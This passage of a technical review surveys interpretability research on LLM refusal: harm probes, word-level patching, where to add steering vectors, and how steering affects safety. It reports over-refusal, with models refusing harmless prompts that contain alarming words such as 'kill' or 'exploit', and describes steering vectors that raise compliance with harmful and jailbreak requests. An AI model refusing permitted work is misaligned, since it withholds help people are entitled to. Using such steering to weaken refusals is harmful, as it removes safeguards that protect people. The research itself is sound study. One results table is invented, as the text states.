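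A better test is to train the probe on prompts whose words don't reveal the answer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does this with XSTest, where "How can I kill a person?" is the counterpart of the Python question. The test prompts were of kinds missing from the training data, so the probes couldn't succeed just by memorising phrases. On four base models, their average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The probes did better than that classifier in all eight test groups for every model.

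The experiment also tested every layer to find the best one to read. The typical choice was at a relative depth between 0.55 and 0.85, depending on the model, and no layer in the first third was chosen with any test group. This fits the idea that telling whether "kill" refers to a process or a person takes more computation than noticing the word. But it doesn't show that the early layers failed, because one could have come a close second.

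The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so even these probes partly detected how dangerous a prompt sounded. Some of the apparent errors may come from debatable labels, since OR-Bench relies on automated moderation to decide which prompts are harmful.

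An untrained network is another useful comparison because it can't represent what a request means. Maruyama and Pace tracked a harmfulness direction at layer 15 during the training of Olmo 3 7B and found that its AUROC was above 0.9 almost from the start, when the weights were still close to random. Random layers don't erase the differences between tokens, so a direction can still pick up the words. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints, but it was high again by the end of training. This is an exploratory experiment on one model, but it suggests that the trained network contains information about harm that doesn't depend on the exact vocabulary.

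### Changing a single word

Other researchers edit a prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) studied whether chat models recommend suitable films and series to teenagers. The researchers took 75 ordinary requests, such as "Could you suggest some engaging TV series for me to binge-watch?", and added a note that the user was a teen. Then they replaced one adjective or short phrase with "explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar". A language model judged whether each reply was suitable.

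The ordinary requests often produced worse replies than the alarming ones. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable recommendations for 80.0% of the original requests, but for only 22.7% of those with "naughty". In five of six models, "explicit" and "naughty" reduced the rate of unsuitable recommendations by 15 to 57 percentage points, although the drop was not statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two models whose refusals the researchers examined, the new words led to many more refusals. In Gemini 3 Flash, the new words instead raised the rate of unsuitable recommendations from 33.3% to more than 90%.

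Misra and colleagues then used activation patching on Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B. One layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the alarming adjective with the vector at the original one, and they also did the reverse. Patching changed the rate of unsuitable replies in both directions, but only in the early layers, and the effect disappeared before the middle of the network. They suggest that early layers encode cues in the words that may trigger safety behaviour regardless of the wider context.

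The new word changes the request, which makes the results harder to interpret. A teenager who asks for explicit films is asking for something unsuitable, so a model that refuses may have understood the request. Gemini's behaviour is also consistent with understanding, since supplying explicit films requires knowing what the word means. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution may alter the meaning. The more troubling failure is in the original requests, where models had the user's age and still recommended films for adults.

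Another difficulty is that a patch at a word's own position stops working once attention has copied the information elsewhere, as with the sentiment words in GPT-2. Suppose attention at layer 3 copies the word "explicit" to the last token, and layers 4 to 30 use it and the user's age to determine the response. The patch would have no effect from layer 4 onward. The patching curve would be the same if layer 3 instead triggered a refusal whenever a word from a fixed list appeared. The curve shows when the information leaves the word's position, but not how the model interprets it afterwards.

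A simple control would be to patch "Korean" in place of "French" in a request for film recommendations. This patch should also work only in the early layers, even though choosing Korean films takes more than an automatic reaction to a word.

### Where the effect of a word goes

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured what happens both at the word and at the end of the prompt. They added an unrelated harm word, such as "bomb", or a matched neutral word, such as "garden", to the end of 96 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, they compared the two versions for 24 pairs of words. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, they split the difference between the two vectors into four parts:

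$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift common to all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is whatever remains.

At the word's own token, 70% to 88% of the difference (measured by squared length) was specific to the word, and it barely predicted whether the model would refuse more often (rank correlation about 0.2). Just before the answer, the common shift accounted for 30% of the difference and the word-specific part for 15%. At that position, movement along the common direction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusals, after the researchers removed the average effects of each prompt and word. The common part was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 onward. Late MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along the common direction, and attention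 reading directly from the word contributed 1%.

These results support the objection to patching a word at its own position. The word's identity is present in early layers, but its effect on refusal appears in later layers and at other tokens, where the patch can't affect it.

Zhang and colleagues also show that single words matter. Across eight models, adding a harm word to harmful requests that the models had previously answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. A model may treat an added word as part of the request even if it wasn't part of what the user originally wanted. When ten words with especially strong effects were added to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals addressed the added word as part of the request.

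Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test because the request stays the same. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one influential word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. At least some refusals therefore depend on wording even when the meaning doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a regression on token embeddings, before the first layer, could predict much of a word's effect. Across 71,583 words, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the shift before the answer. But how far a word's own vector already pointed along the refusal direction did not predict the shift. The embeddings contained the information, and later layers produced its effect on refusal.

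### Same vocabulary, different intent

A model that responds to intent should distinguish between prompts that share alarming words but ask for different things. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. They hid each prompt's tokens one at a time and measured how much the probability of a refusal changed. They then had GPT-4o use the most influential words to write a harmless counterpart to each prompt, such as a question about education or about protecting a computer system.

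A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, given standard safety training by reinforcement learning, responded safely to 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. It still solved 91.8% of the problems on a mathematics test, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. It refused prompts containing sensitive words, almost regardless of what they asked for.

Liu and colleagues then trained another version on similar harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and discouraged it from relying on the chat template. It refused only 32.7% of the harmless counterparts, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts stayed at 98.0%. The test somewhat favoured this version, because the same procedure had produced both the test's harmless prompts and those used in training. But its average rate of false refusals on three other collections also fell, from 74.3% to 31.0%.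 The reliance on vocabulary therefore came largely from the training, and different examples could reduce it.

Real requests provide similar evidence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them.

Neither result shows what information the layers contain. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal and found that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. So even if refusal depends on words, a harm probe at the same layer might detect more than words.

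### Probes and misleading wording

A test unrelated to safety gives some idea of how well probes can work despite misleading words. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a model would need to do to answer a query. Each query had three separate labels for whether the model needed outside information, whether it had to process that information, and whether it would change anything in the world, for example by booking a flight.

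The researchers then had a language model write queries whose wording pointed to the wrong label. One describes a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests an inventory lookup, but the query already supplies the number it asks for. A second language model checked the labels without seeing the intended answers.

| Method | All three labels correct, ordinary queries | All three labels correct, misleading queries |
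|---|---|---|
| Probes on four chat models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes lost more than 30 percentage points on the misleading queries, but their lead over the best text-only method grew from between 7 and 9 points to between 20 and 24. They must have used information that the word counts and sentence embeddings did not capture. Keeman's emotion probes, which worked on texts without emotion words, and a harm direction shared by several languages also suggest that the signal reflects more than specific words.

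Probes for the three labels in Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layers 7, 14 and 16 of 32, counting from 1. At layer 1 they were already 87% to 93% accurate on each label. Choo and colleagues made this comparison with ordinary queries, so it doesn't show probes at which layers are least affected by misleading wording.

Their results also suggest that a model's answers can be an incomplete guide to what it represents. When the Llama model classified the ordinary queries in words, it got all three labels right only 68.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the probes. In *False Sense of Security*, however, direct questions worked far better than probes on new data, so neither method reliably measures everything a model represents. A poor verbal answer may mean only that the model did not apply the researchers' definitions as intended.

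### An experiment that could separate words from meaning

The clearest test would vary alarming words and harmful meaning independently. A small set of prompts might look like this:

| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I kill a noisy neighbour? | How do I stop a noisy neighbour from ever waking up? |
| Harmless | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I stop a Python process? |

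XSTest covers only prompts with alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorts existing prompts into four groups, harmful and harmless, each with and without alarming words. It reports a harm-probe score of 0.98 for harmful prompts without alarming words and 0.23 for harmless prompts with them, but the groups come from different collections and may differ in phrasing. A stronger design would use the same writers and sentence patterns for all four groups and test on topics missing from the training data. Otherwise a probe could succeed by learning which topics are usually harmless, such as Python.

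Researchers would train two probes at every layer, one on all four groups and the other only on the groups where words and meaning agree (harmful prompts with alarming words and harmless prompts with plain ones). Many existing probes are trained in much the same way as the second. Researchers would then test both probes on the groups where words and meaning conflict.

The useful measure would be the probability that the probe scores a harmful prompt in plain words above a harmless prompt with alarming words. This probability would be near 0 for a probe that responded only to alarming words and near 1 for one that responded only to harm. The following results are invented and assume a 32-layer model and 100 test prompts in each group.

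| Training and test | Word counts | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested where words and meaning agree | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained where they agree, tested where they conflict | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Trained on all four groups, tested where they conflict | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Every layer would look excellent on the ordinary test in the first row. In the second row, every probe would usually rank the conflicting prompts in the wrong order, much like the probes in *False Sense of Security*. But the third row would show that the information about harm was available at layer 16 and that the first probe had not used it.

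At layer 1, the score of 0.60 would be only 0.05 higher than the word counts' score. With 100 prompts in each group, the standard error is about 0.04, so this gap would not be convincing evidence that the layer represented meaning. If layer 1 scored 0.90 instead, the early signal would clearly track more than alarming words.

The experiment should also include a probe on the average token embedding, which is a stronger baseline than word counts. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how well a probe can do on random layers. If a probe on a trained layer did better than all of these, its advantage would have to come from something the network had learned about words in context.

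It may be impossible to separate words from meaning completely. Zhang and colleagues tried to edit harmful prompts, but for about a quarter of them found no replacement that kept the meaning without an association with harm. Sometimes an alarming word is the subject of the request. The plainly worded harmful prompts would also tend to be more indirect, as in the example about the neighbour, so a probe might miss them because the request is obscure. Human ratings of how clear and how harmful each prompt is could help to match the groups.

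A high score would show that harmfulness can be read from a layer's activations, but the model might not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers could take the last token's vector from a plainly worded harmful prompt and insert it into the run on a harmless prompt with alarming words. This patch should make refusal more likely if the vector carries harmful meaning that the model uses, and less likely if it carries only information about alarming words. A weak effect would be hard to interpret because later layers could still use information about the original words from the other tokens, but a clear rise in refusals would be hard to explain by vocabulary.

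## Which layers should a steering vector act on?

The best layer for a probe may be a poor one for steering. A probe only has to find information that is already present at a layer, while a steering vector has to change what the model writes, which usually means that later layers must respond to it.

Results for refusal seem to conflict. Steering about 30% of the way through the network was highly effective in a model with 30 billion parameters and almost useless in one with 1 billion. The two experiments also differed in the strength and frequency of steering and in how the result was measured. These differences may matter as much as the layer.

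### What later layers do to an added vector

Suppose an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$. A recursion in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows the change from there. With $F_k$ for the total update of layer $k$ and a tilde for the steered run,

$$\tilde x_\ell = x_\ell + \alpha v, \qquad \tilde x_{k+1} = \tilde x_k + F_k(\tilde x_k).$$

Subtracting the unsteered run gives the difference at the end of the network:

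$$\tilde x_L - x_L = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}\big[F_k(\tilde x_k) - F_k(x_k)\big].$$

The first term is the vector itself, which stays in the stream. The sum is the response of the later layers. This response amplifies the vector if it points the same way, weakens or cancels it if it points the opposite way, and otherwise changes the direction of the overall shift. If each of 20 later layers added 10% to the current shift, the shift would end up 6.7 times as long. If each removed 10%, the shift would end up at 12% of its original length.

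All of these effects occur in practice. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between the steered and unsteered vectors at the last token grew from about 12° at the steering layer to more than 40° at the final layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors that improve a model's reasoning. One layer after these vectors were added, the shifts they caused were still nearly uniform, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The similarities then fell, but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the later layers.

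*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) gives an example of cancellation in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. These models carry a signal of how far the process has advanced, which probes can read. When the experimenters changed this signal at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change, and probes at the final layers gave nearly the same readings as in a normal run.

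### Too early and too late

A difference of means taken in the first few layers mostly reflects which words the two sets of prompts contain, and adding it may not produce the effect that a harmful request has on later layers. Taking the direction from a deeper layer and adding it early doesn't solve the problem, because a property can have different directions at different depths. The layers in between may not respond to the vector, or may distort it before it reaches the layers where it could have an effect.

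Adding the vector very late leaves few layers to process it. A vector added after the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and the output matrix, so it raises the probability of much the same words whatever the prompt. It can make "Sorry" more likely, but it can't change how the model assesses the request. It also affects only the next-token prediction at the position where it is added. A vector added earlier changes what later tokens receive through attention, so it can influence the rest of the answer directly.

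How late a steering vector can be added depends on the token position. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that takes both images and text by adding vectors at the image tokens, and vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. Erasing the image tokens' activations was catastrophic in the early layers but had much less effect from about halfway through the network, which suggests that the model had largely stopped using those tokens by then. A vector added late at the last token could still have worked.

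### Why a fixed strength weakens with depth

The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that its length grows exponentially with depth in every model tested. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so a steering vector's effect depends on its size relative to the stream.

Suppose the stream has length 25 at layer 0 and grows by 4.5% per layer, and the steering vector always has length 5. The last column gives the angle by which the vector turns the stream if the two are perpendicular.

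| Layer | Length of the stream | Steering vector as a share | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 20% | 11.3° |
| 15 | 48.4 | 10% | 5.9° |
| 30 | 93.6 | 5% | 3.1° |

The vector would need a length of 18.7 at layer 30 to have the same relative size as at layer 0. A sweep that uses the same strength at every layer therefore favours early layers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a later layer is a poor place to steer when the vector was just too small there.

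The usual remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the stream's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$x' = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert\, \hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means a tenth of the stream's length at any layer. This also makes models easier to compare. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a strength of 60 in a Qwen model had the same kind of effect as a strength of 2 in a Llama model. The number for Qwen was so large because the experimenters ran it in a compressed 4-bit format, which raised the length of its stream at layer 10 from about 50 to about 430. As a share of that length, 60 is only 14%.

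Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect, though. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its steering in proportion to the length of the stream, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. Steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent, which the paper attributes to the 2.5-fold increase in strength. But the stream was also 2.5 times longer, so the relative strength was the same. Layers near the output may be more sensitive to steering. In a 9-billion-parameter model, by contrast, most features at layer 36 of 42 needed more strength than the experiment allowed.

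Activation vectors also differ in length between tokens. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately long activation vector in Llama and Qwen models. Scaling a steering vector by an average length that includes this token could steer the other tokens far too strongly.

### Steering toward refusal in Sarvam-30B

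Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. To find where this gap arises, Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and all its layers but the first send each token through a few of 128 alternative MLPs, called experts.

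The experiment used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A probe could identify the language 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% of the time at layer 11, compared with 17% for random guessing. At layer 11, the harm directions for different languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, so a failure to detect harm is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

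Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction from the difference between runs where the model refused and runs where it complied. It was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The difference between refusing and complying was largest in the last layers, which fits other evidence that models write refusal late. The cosine may be low partly because the two directions were taken at different token positions, as in earlier comparisons of harm and refusal.

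#### One addition

The researchers first added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to measure the log-probability of a refusal token at later layers.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| With steering | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Difference | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

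At layer 10, adding the steering vector made the refusal token 5.5 times as likely. The effect was almost intact at layer 12 and had fallen to about a third by layer 14, although Kompella and Mahajan write that it fades within about two layers. At the output, the refusal token was only about a quarter as likely as without steering. Adding the vector at several layers extended the effect by only one or two layers, and adding it at layer 15 alone had no effect.

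This measurement may understate what one addition can do. Even without steering, the refusal token had a log-probability of −38 at the output, so the model had practically no chance of producing it next. That would make sense if the next token had to be something else, such as the start of the model's reasoning. The vector could still have influenced that reasoning, and through it the final answer.

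#### Repeated additions

Adding the vector at every generated token had a large effect. At layer 10, with a vector about 27% as long as the residual stream, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered. It also refused 4% of the harmless ones. With a random vector of the same length, it refused about 13% of those harmful requests, so most of the effect depended on the vector's direction.

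Repetition probably works because each addition can change the next word, which then passes through all 19 layers and influences everything that follows. Once the reasoning describes a request as harmful, a refusal becomes much more likely, even if the effect of the original addition has faded. But the experiment doesn't prove that repetition is necessary, because the researchers judged the single addition by token probabilities and the repeated one by finished answers. Counting refusals in finished answers after a single addition would have been a fairer comparison.

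They then repeated the experiment at five of the 19 layers, with the same fixed strength.

| Layer | Relative depth | Harmful requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.67 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.78 | 29% |

Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. The fall after layer 10 is large enough to suggest a real change, but using a fixed steering strength probably exaggerates it. If the stream were twice as long at layer 14 as at layer 10, the vector's length relative to the stream would drop from 27% at layer 10 to about 13% at layer 14. At layer 5 it was probably more than 27%. The sweep also doesn't show how many harmless requests the model refused at each layer, so some of the early success could come from the vector making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

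The small differences among the first three layers mean little, because the paper gives both 65% and 80% for layer 10 at the same strength, apparently from separate runs. This gap is larger than the one between layers 5 and 8.

Adding the refusal direction was much less effective, producing at most one refusal in five attempts. This small test suggests that a direction can separate refusals from other answers even if adding it rarely makes the model refuse.

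#### Changing the last layer

The researchers could also increase refusals at layer 18, but by halving the attention output rather than adding a vector. Attention at that layer pushed the model away from refusal, while the experts pushed it toward refusal. With the attention output halved, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and it newly refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. When the researchers doubled the experts' output instead, perplexity more than doubled and the answers got worse.

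The researchers found similar opposing contributions in the late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. Amplifying its late experts raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points, to 59%, before the text broke down. They couldn't use that model to test the account of repeated steering because it doesn't write out its reasoning. It's also unclear whether steering Sarvam-30B at layer 10 or layer 18 degrades its output less, because they didn't measure perplexity for steering at layer 10.

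### Predicting the best layer from output words

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a test that needs no trial steering. It applies the logit lens at each layer and measures how often the correct next token comes first:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb 1\Big[\arg\max_u \big(W_U\,\phi(x_\ell^{(i)})\big)_u = t_i\Big],$$

where $t_i$ is the answer to prompt $i$, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". If 30 of 100 answers come first at layer 20, the score there is 0.30. Billa recommends steering at the layer with the highest score.

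To check this, Billa used five kinds of task, including arithmetic and sequences such as the months of the year. At each layer, the steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with one chosen answer minus the mean activation on the other prompts. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero through layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern. The layer with the highest score was the best or almost the best choice for four of the five tasks. For geography, the highest score was at the last layer, where steering had almost no effect, but leaving that layer out of the search fixed the problem.

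Billa distinguishes three situations. If even a small MLP can't recover the answer from a layer, that layer has nothing to steer. If the MLP can recover the answer but the logit lens can't, the layer contains the information, but in a form that steering with a difference of means doesn't turn into the right output. Steering works once the logit lens can also recover the answer. With sequences of days, months or letters, for example, the MLP was 91% accurate at layer 5, but the logit-lens score stayed at zero until layer 18.

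The test also helps predict which concepts respond to steering. In five models, the highest score in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 pairs of opposites and categories, such as Europe and Asia. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and don't respond. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the two largest.

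The predictor favours late layers because it measures how directly a vector translates into an output word, which tends to rise with depth. Billa's measure of success, the probability of one output word, also tends to rise with depth. Controlling for depth lowered the correlation across the five tasks from 0.78 to 0.51, so the predictor adds useful information, but less than the uncontrolled correlation implies.

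#### Readable layers and steerable layers

A trained linear probe's accuracy was a poor guide to which layers to steer. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in early layers had no effect. On sequences, steering at the layer where the probe did best raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. This fits the finding that removing features behind a toxicity probe's score can leave the next word unchanged.

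The probe's accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer, "November". If the probe had to separate these from the rest, it could be 98% accurate by never predicting "November". The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the early layers contained the information, but it is a good reason not to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy.

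Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied a similar problem in fact editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they tested whether locating a fact in a model tells you which layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, knew. To locate each fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, restored the original vectors at a few layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then changed the weights of one MLP to make the model give a false answer.

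How well restoration worked at a layer did not predict how well editing would work there. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between restoration and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

Edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation between layers must come from the last layer. Among the other layers, there is little variation for the location of a fact to explain. Hase and colleagues changed weights instead of activations, but the main lesson still applies to steering. An intervention can work well at a layer other than the one where the original information has its largest effect, because later layers can respond to the change.

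### Why the refusal results differ

Billa also tested refusal, in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Because a refusal has no single correct token, Billa predicted where steering would work from how well each layer's direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. Steering had almost no effect at the four layers tested between 0 and 5 and a strong effect from layer 8 onward. Billa's method selected layer 13.

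Layer 5 has a relative depth of 0.33 in this model and 0.28 in Sarvam-30B, where it was one of the best layers. Depth alone can't explain the difference in results, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Kompella and Mahajan | Billa |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 billion parameters, reasons before answering | 1 billion parameters, answers directly |
| Length of the added vector | The same at every layer | In proportion to the difference of means at that layer |
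| Main measure | Refusals in finished answers, with steering at every generated token | Change in next-token probability |

The vector's length could matter a great deal. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ less in early layers, so a vector scaled in proportion to that difference steers only weakly there. The steering vectors used in Sarvam-30B had a fixed length instead, which made early-layer steering relatively strong.

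Small effects can also build up over a long answer. Suppose steering raises the chance of a cautious remark by 3 percentage points at each of 50 places in the model's reasoning, and one such remark is enough to cause a refusal. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%. A test that measures only the next token would detect just the 3-point increase.

The two experiments also changed refusal in opposite directions. Later layers can act on a harm signal added early, but if one is removed early, they can detect the harm again from the words of the request, which are still there.

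Billa also generated full answers with steering at layer 0, and they were identical to the unsteered ones, so measurement isn't the whole explanation. The direction at layer 0 was also much worse at separating the prompts. No experiment has varied all these factors one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes. Steering just past the middle worked in both models, at layer 10 in Sarvam-30B (relative depth 0.56) and from layer 8 in the Llama model (0.53), so that is a sensible place to start the search when steering refusal. For changing a single factual answer, Billa's results favour starting much later. Steering at the middle layer failed to make two models answer "Paris" instead of "London", but steering at layer 22 of 26 worked in one and at layer 13 of 16 in the other.

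### Does one layer suit every prompt?

The best layer can also change from one prompt to the next. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives the example of steering a review toward positive sentiment, which may involve concepts such as acting in a film review but flavour in a restaurant review. If the model represents these concepts at different depths, no single layer will be best for both.

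They tested 13 kinds of behaviour with two-choice questions. For each question, they steered at seven strengths and measured how quickly the model's preference changed:

$$m(\alpha) = \log p_\alpha(y_+) - \log p_\alpha(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the desired answer and $y_-$ the other. The slope of $m$ against $\alpha$ is the question's steerability. A slope of 1.26 means that raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 3.5.

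The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Choosing the best layer for every question would have raised average steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. These gains are an upper limit for a practical method, because finding the best layer this way requires testing every layer on each question with the desired answer already known.

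Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the layer from the text of the prompt. With a standard difference-of-means vector, choosing the layer this way raised steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in the Llama model and from 1.49 to 1.68 in the Qwen model. Adapting the vector to each prompt while keeping the layer fixed worked better, scoring 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen, and adapting both worked best.

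The choice of layer mattered more in one test of open-ended answers about safety. In the Llama model, steering at a fixed layer had almost no average effect (a slope of −0.05), while choosing the layer for each prompt gave a slope of 0.86. Choosing per prompt raised the share of examples that moved in the intended direction only from 48% to 56%.

### Choosing a layer by curvature or spread

Other researchers look for a good layer in the geometry of the vectors. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in the steering vector. They define a loss $L(v)$ that is low when the steered model is likely to begin with a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and compute its matrix of second derivatives,

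$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v).$$

A small change in the vector along a high-curvature direction, which they call sharp, can have a large effect that varies from prompt to prompt. The effect is smaller and more consistent along flat directions. They choose the layer where the flat part of the vector alone pushes the fewest test prompts the wrong way. The table gives the best of the three layers tested in each case, with the share of prompts that still went the wrong way.

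| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Honest disagreement | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

No single layer suits every behaviour, and the order of the behaviours by best layer differs between models. For refusal, the best layer was about 30% of the way through Llama and Mistral but about 74% of the way through Qwen. Steering at that layer in Qwen still pushed 71% of the prompts the wrong way, so the result is weak evidence for steering there. For refusal in Mistral, the researchers tested only layers 8, 10 and 12, so a deeper layer could have been better.

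*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer without test prompts. Each pair of examples, one showing the behaviour and one not, gives a displacement between two vectors, and the steering vector is the average of these displacements. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, scores layers higher when the two groups are well separated and the displacements point in similar directions. TopoSteer instead picks the layer where the displacements are most spread out. To measure the spread, it standardises each coordinate, treats each displacement as a point, and calculates the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of straight lines between points that connects them all.

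Nguyen and colleagues justify this preference by arguing that the spread contains information that separation and alignment miss, though an average seems more representative when its examples are similar. They tested the method on six personality traits and similar behaviours in five models, steering at one, two or three layers. They report that the method beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied once and lost four times.

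The count matches a variant that first rescales every displacement to length 1. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied once. This weakens the argument for the method, because the better variant discards differences in length, which were part of the spread the method was meant to measure.

The choice of layer still made a difference in some models. In Llama-8B, steering at one layer raised the average probability of the desired answer from 77.6% to 80.0% when the layer was picked at random, 81.3% when it was picked with LayerNavigator and 83.4% with TopoSteer. In Qwen-7B, all the methods were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. For one trait in Llama-8B, steering at early layers had little effect and steering at layer 15 helped, but steering at some other layers made the model worse than it was without steering.

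### What steering costs in safety

A steering vector unrelated to refusal can still weaken a model's safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tested vectors for willingness to be corrected, power-seeking and self-awareness. They measured how often three models complied with harmful requests, averaging over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

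| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

To correct a vector, Li and Kasneci searched for one direction whose removal would restore refusals, preserve the intended effect and limit false refusals. The corrected vectors kept 88% of the original effect on average in the larger Qwen model and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less, lowering compliance in the smaller Qwen model only from 35.0% to 33.6%. The damage therefore seems to come from a part of the vector that the intended behaviour largely doesn't need and that the standard refusal direction doesn't capture well.

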